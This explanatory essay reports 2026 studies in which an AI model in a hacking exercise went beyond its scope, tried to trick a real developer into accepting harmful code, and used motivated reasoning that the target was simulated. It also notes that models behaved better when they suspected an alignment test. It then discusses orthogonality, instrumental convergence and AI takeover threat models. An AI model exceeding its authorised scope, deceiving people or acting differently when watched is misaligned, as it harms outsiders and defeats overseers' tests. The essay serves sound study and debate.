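An incident in July 2026 made it possible to compare an AI's moral judgements with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AIs, had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the testers had turned off Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to trick a software developer outside the test into accepting harmful code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) confirms that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

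Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in a simulation to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

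With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers allowed to continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The direct prohibition changed its behavior much more than the information that someone would get hurt.

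Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, if the researchers asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

This looks like the separation between moral understanding and motivation that Dung describes, but the models' reasoning makes that less clear. Mythos 5's reasoning often included bad arguments that the developer was part of the simulation. For example, it concluded that the developer was an AI because the developer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have left the same instructions. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were for the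 target not being real, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning to complete its task.

A model that cared nothing about harm would have had little reason to make these excuses. The models that made them may have had some tendency to avoid hurting people, but one weaker than their tendency to finish the job. However, the models considered harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so greater ability did not make the reasoning more honest.

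Other tests have had better results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. Two Anthropic models often refused to help with some of the research, but they refused openly rather than secretly sabotaging it. These results suggest that misconduct in one kind of task need not extend to others, although they don't show whether the models behaved well out of concern for anyone.

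Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether more capable models behave better by placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasoning of the models that stopped before doing so.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
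| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
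| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate rose with ability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 made no attempts, mostly because it ran into obstacles or predicted that it would, so this result may be due more to limited ability than to ethical restraint. GPT-6 Astra's rate is harder to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its output described the results it was getting as fabricated.

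Anthropic's later models were capable but rarely attacked, which broke the pattern. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being in a test explains the improvement. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. When they read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the recreated incident, they found more signs that it suspected such a test, and models with that suspicion generally did not attack.

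## How does the paper relate to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis?

Two years after the Munich conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the standard statement of the view that a superintelligence need not share human values. Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be far along one axis whatever its position on the other. In the same way, an AI could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

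Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve ends. This skill can serve almost any goal, though he noted that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated one, and that an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also warned that some logically possible combinations of intelligence and goals, including great intelligence with respect for people, might be hard to build.

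One reason to accept the thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Someone who believes a kettle is hot will keep her hand away only if she also wants to avoid a burn. If Hume was right, learning moral facts could not by itself give an AI a new goal. But Bostrom thought his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have a desire strong enough to override any belief that moved it. It might be extremely intelligent without forming beliefs of that kind. Or engineers might build a mind so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires.

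Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom did not take sides, because someone with that preference could still be an excellent planner, and an excellent planner with bad goals could be dangerous whether or not it counts as rational.

### Possible goals and likely behaviour

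Bostrom does not cite Fox and Shulman, and his text contains no evidence that their paper influenced him. He does cite another manuscript from 2010, Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, but only in a note on why an agent might change its goals to make its promises credible. Bostrom's paper and Fox and Shulman's both draw on Omohundro, which could explain their similarities.

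The two papers use similar ideas of intelligence. According to Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Fox and Shulman used AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, as their general model. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could represent, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but the description works for any reward. Fox and Shulman noted that AIXI cannot revise the reward it pursues. This makes it a clear example of intelligence without benevolence, but it can't show whether a different kind of mind would come to care about people by reflecting on its goals.

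The papers' conclusions differ because orthogonality is only about final goals, while an AI can also be benevolent as a means to something else.

| | The AI needs people | The AI can do without people |
|---|---|---|
| **Human welfare is a final goal** | It treats them well | It treats them well |
| **Human welfare is not a final goal** | It treats them well while it needs them | It has no reason to treat them well |

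If orthogonality is true, an AI in the bottom row could have any level of intelligence. But it would still treat people well for as long as it needed them. Fox and Shulman argue from power asymmetry that a superintelligence might not need people, which would put it in the bottom right-hand corner.

Bostrom made the same point at the end of his paper. He imagined an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that helps it calculate them. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its intelligence and final goal would not have changed.

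The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. If 999 out of every 1,000 ways of building a superintelligence produced a benevolent one, Bostrom's thesis could still be true, but superintelligence would be strong evidence of benevolence. Fox and Shulman therefore needed the further claim that benevolence is unlikely unless an AI's makers plan for it. They could also be right even if the orthogonality thesis were false. For example, it would be false if every superintelligence had to want either to prove theorems or to compose music, but neither of those goals is human welfare.

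### From indifference to harm

Being much more powerful than people removes an AI's reason to help them, but doesn't give it a reason to harm them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis provides one. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, goal preservation, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI with almost any final goal might therefore want the land and energy that people depend on, or want to stop people from interfering with it.

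Even a modest goal could have this effect. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them quickly, but it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. If it could gather more resources without giving up anything it cared about, it might keep gathering them to check again.

Neither paper shows that any particular AI will be hostile. Bostrom thought that people might be able to build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, and Fox and Shulman's advice to design benevolence into AIs would be pointless if this were impossible. In the LessWrong entry, Fox wrote that an AI would be good for humanity only if human welfare was among its final goals.

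Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that convergence is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Power might be useful for many different goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will seek it, or seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. An AI with several goals might hold back from seeking power in the same way.

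This is a good objection to treating convergence as proof of catastrophe. But Thorstad's concern for other people is what prevents the robbery, and Fox and Shulman argued that nobody should assume an AI will have that concern. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. The hacking experiments with Mythos 5 show why an answer like this is limited evidence of what a model would do.

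Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how well convergence can predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown. He treated the goals as random and asked which options the agent would probably choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be able either to rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise the chance of one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. If it finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, it will rule out the worthless one, because this raises its chance of a perfect result from five-sixths to certainty. If it finds only one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, it will make that one more likely, because ruling out another outcome would give the perfect one only a one-third chance. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option it is more likely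 to choose.

Tarsney found that the prediction of convergence is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about whatever it likes would be attractive to almost any agent. People would also be least able to reward or punish such an agent. So convergence is most informative in the situation that worried Fox and Shulman, though Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have random goals.

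An AI that might lose has less reason to fight. Shulman made this point in the manuscript that Bostrom cites, and suggested that people could reduce the AI's motive further by credibly offering it more for cooperating. Suppose an AI values defeating humanity at 100, trying and failing at 0, and cooperating at 40. It does better by fighting than by cooperating only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If people raise their offer to 70, its chance must be above 70 per cent.

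### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote a longer defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly in answer to Waser and Kornai. He concedes that the thesis is false if read literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent could hardly remain brilliant if it wanted to impress people who would like it to be less capable. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not impossibly complex and does not refer to their intelligence.

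Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis were false, there would have to be some goal, perhaps making paperclips, that no highly intelligent machine could have. Even a rich society that badly wanted to build a highly intelligent machine with that goal, and had a million years to do it, would have to fail.

He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Suppose someone connects it to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they act like a superintelligence that wants paperclips, so anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think an Oracle is impossible. That is hard to believe, because any superintelligence would have to be able to predict the results of actions.

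This is a strong argument that such agents are possible. But Armstrong says his arguments only make orthogonality more likely, and don't prove it, for agents people could actually build. He also expects real designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those designers that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, which is very close to Fox and Shulman's practical advice.

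### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for danger from AI uses "superintelligence" in two senses. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean a mind that surpasses humans at nearly everything, but when they argue that it could have any goal, they mean only that it would be good at achieving whatever goal it had. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a mind that surpassed them at nearly everything should be able to too.

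Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In stories about dangerous AI, such a machine might realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Yet it never seems to realise that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could think so far beyond the board would not also question its goal.

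Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider these moral thoughts and reject them. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is also false when neither affects the game.

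Dung's reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* is that an AI able to reconsider its goals might have no motive to change them.

These replies rely on goal preservation, which Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author question in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because rationality requires an agent to pursue the goals it has, and an abandoned goal is no longer one of them.

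Müller and Cannon may be right about rationality, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on an agent feeling bound by the rules of rationality. His agent keeps its goals because it judges any change by the goals it already has. How far real AIs will work like this depends on how people build them. Even if a superintelligence would question its goals, as Müller and Cannon argue, it might not decide to care about people.

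### Feeling other people's pain

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that a mind that fully understood other people could not be indifferent to them. He argues that someone who doesn't know what another person's pain feels like is ignorant of a fact about the world. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone touch another person feel the touch on their own body. He thinks a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a far better version of this ability, so it would feel everyone's pain as its own and could not hurt people wantonly.

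Pearce accepts that an AI without consciousness could lack this understanding and still transform the world. In a comment under the essay, Gordon Worley objected that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, and that an AI might work differently. The site's author replied that an unconscious AI could take over the world, but would not be a full-spectrum intelligence.

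That reply concedes most of what matters to Fox and Shulman. An AI could surpass people in practically every field by predicting what they will do, without sharing their feelings. Even if it did share them, it might not be benevolent. Someone who felt the pain of every patient she saw might become a nurse, or she might avoid hospitals. Pearce also doesn't expect a full-spectrum superintelligence to favour humans as they are now, and thinks it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel".

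### Moral facts and motivation

The argument from moral realism and moral internalism is harder to dismiss, because many philosophers accept its premises. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

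Häggström points out that a superintelligence would also need to be able to discover the moral facts. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it. But he admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon, because a machine whose only goal at first was to win at Go could reason its way to a better one.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent ethics papers and give good advice but feel no inclination to follow it herself. An internalist can accept that such a person exists and deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to act well. Similarly, an AI might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply that the AI had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

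This argument works against anyone who hopes to predict an AI's behaviour from the meaning of "moral judgement". It works less well against someone who thinks that a deep enough understanding of morality in fact changes what a mind wants. Bostrom replies that an AI could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is necessary to understand moral facts fully. His reply shows that such an AI is possible, but not that it is likely. Dung accepts that *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* mostly answers objections to orthogonality, and that its evidence for orthogonality, which comes from systems trained with rewards, is only tentative.

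Recent work has not settled the matter. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends the view that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt objective values whatever its designers want. But it also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, which is why people can deserve praise or blame. An AI that was a moral agent could presumably break them too.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) separates moral intention from moral motivation. A person can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to keep it, and an AI might likewise intend to act morally without feelings. If so, engineers might not need to settle the dispute about internalism to build a moral AI, but they would still need to give it the right intentions.

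*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that scenarios in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. But a mosquito's needs, which include blood, also shape what it learns, so even if intelligence always came with values, those values might not be kind.

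A perfectly moral superintelligence might not be benevolent towards humans either. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: if only pleasure mattered morally, an AI might have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way.

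Häggström, developing a suggestion by Armstrong, also describes a possibility between orthogonality and the Tall Order. As a superintelligence revised its goals, it might settle on one of a limited number of final goals, depending on where it started. Some of these might be good for people and others terrible. Its makers would then have less freedom to choose its goals than orthogonality implies, but they would still need to find out which starting points led to good goals.
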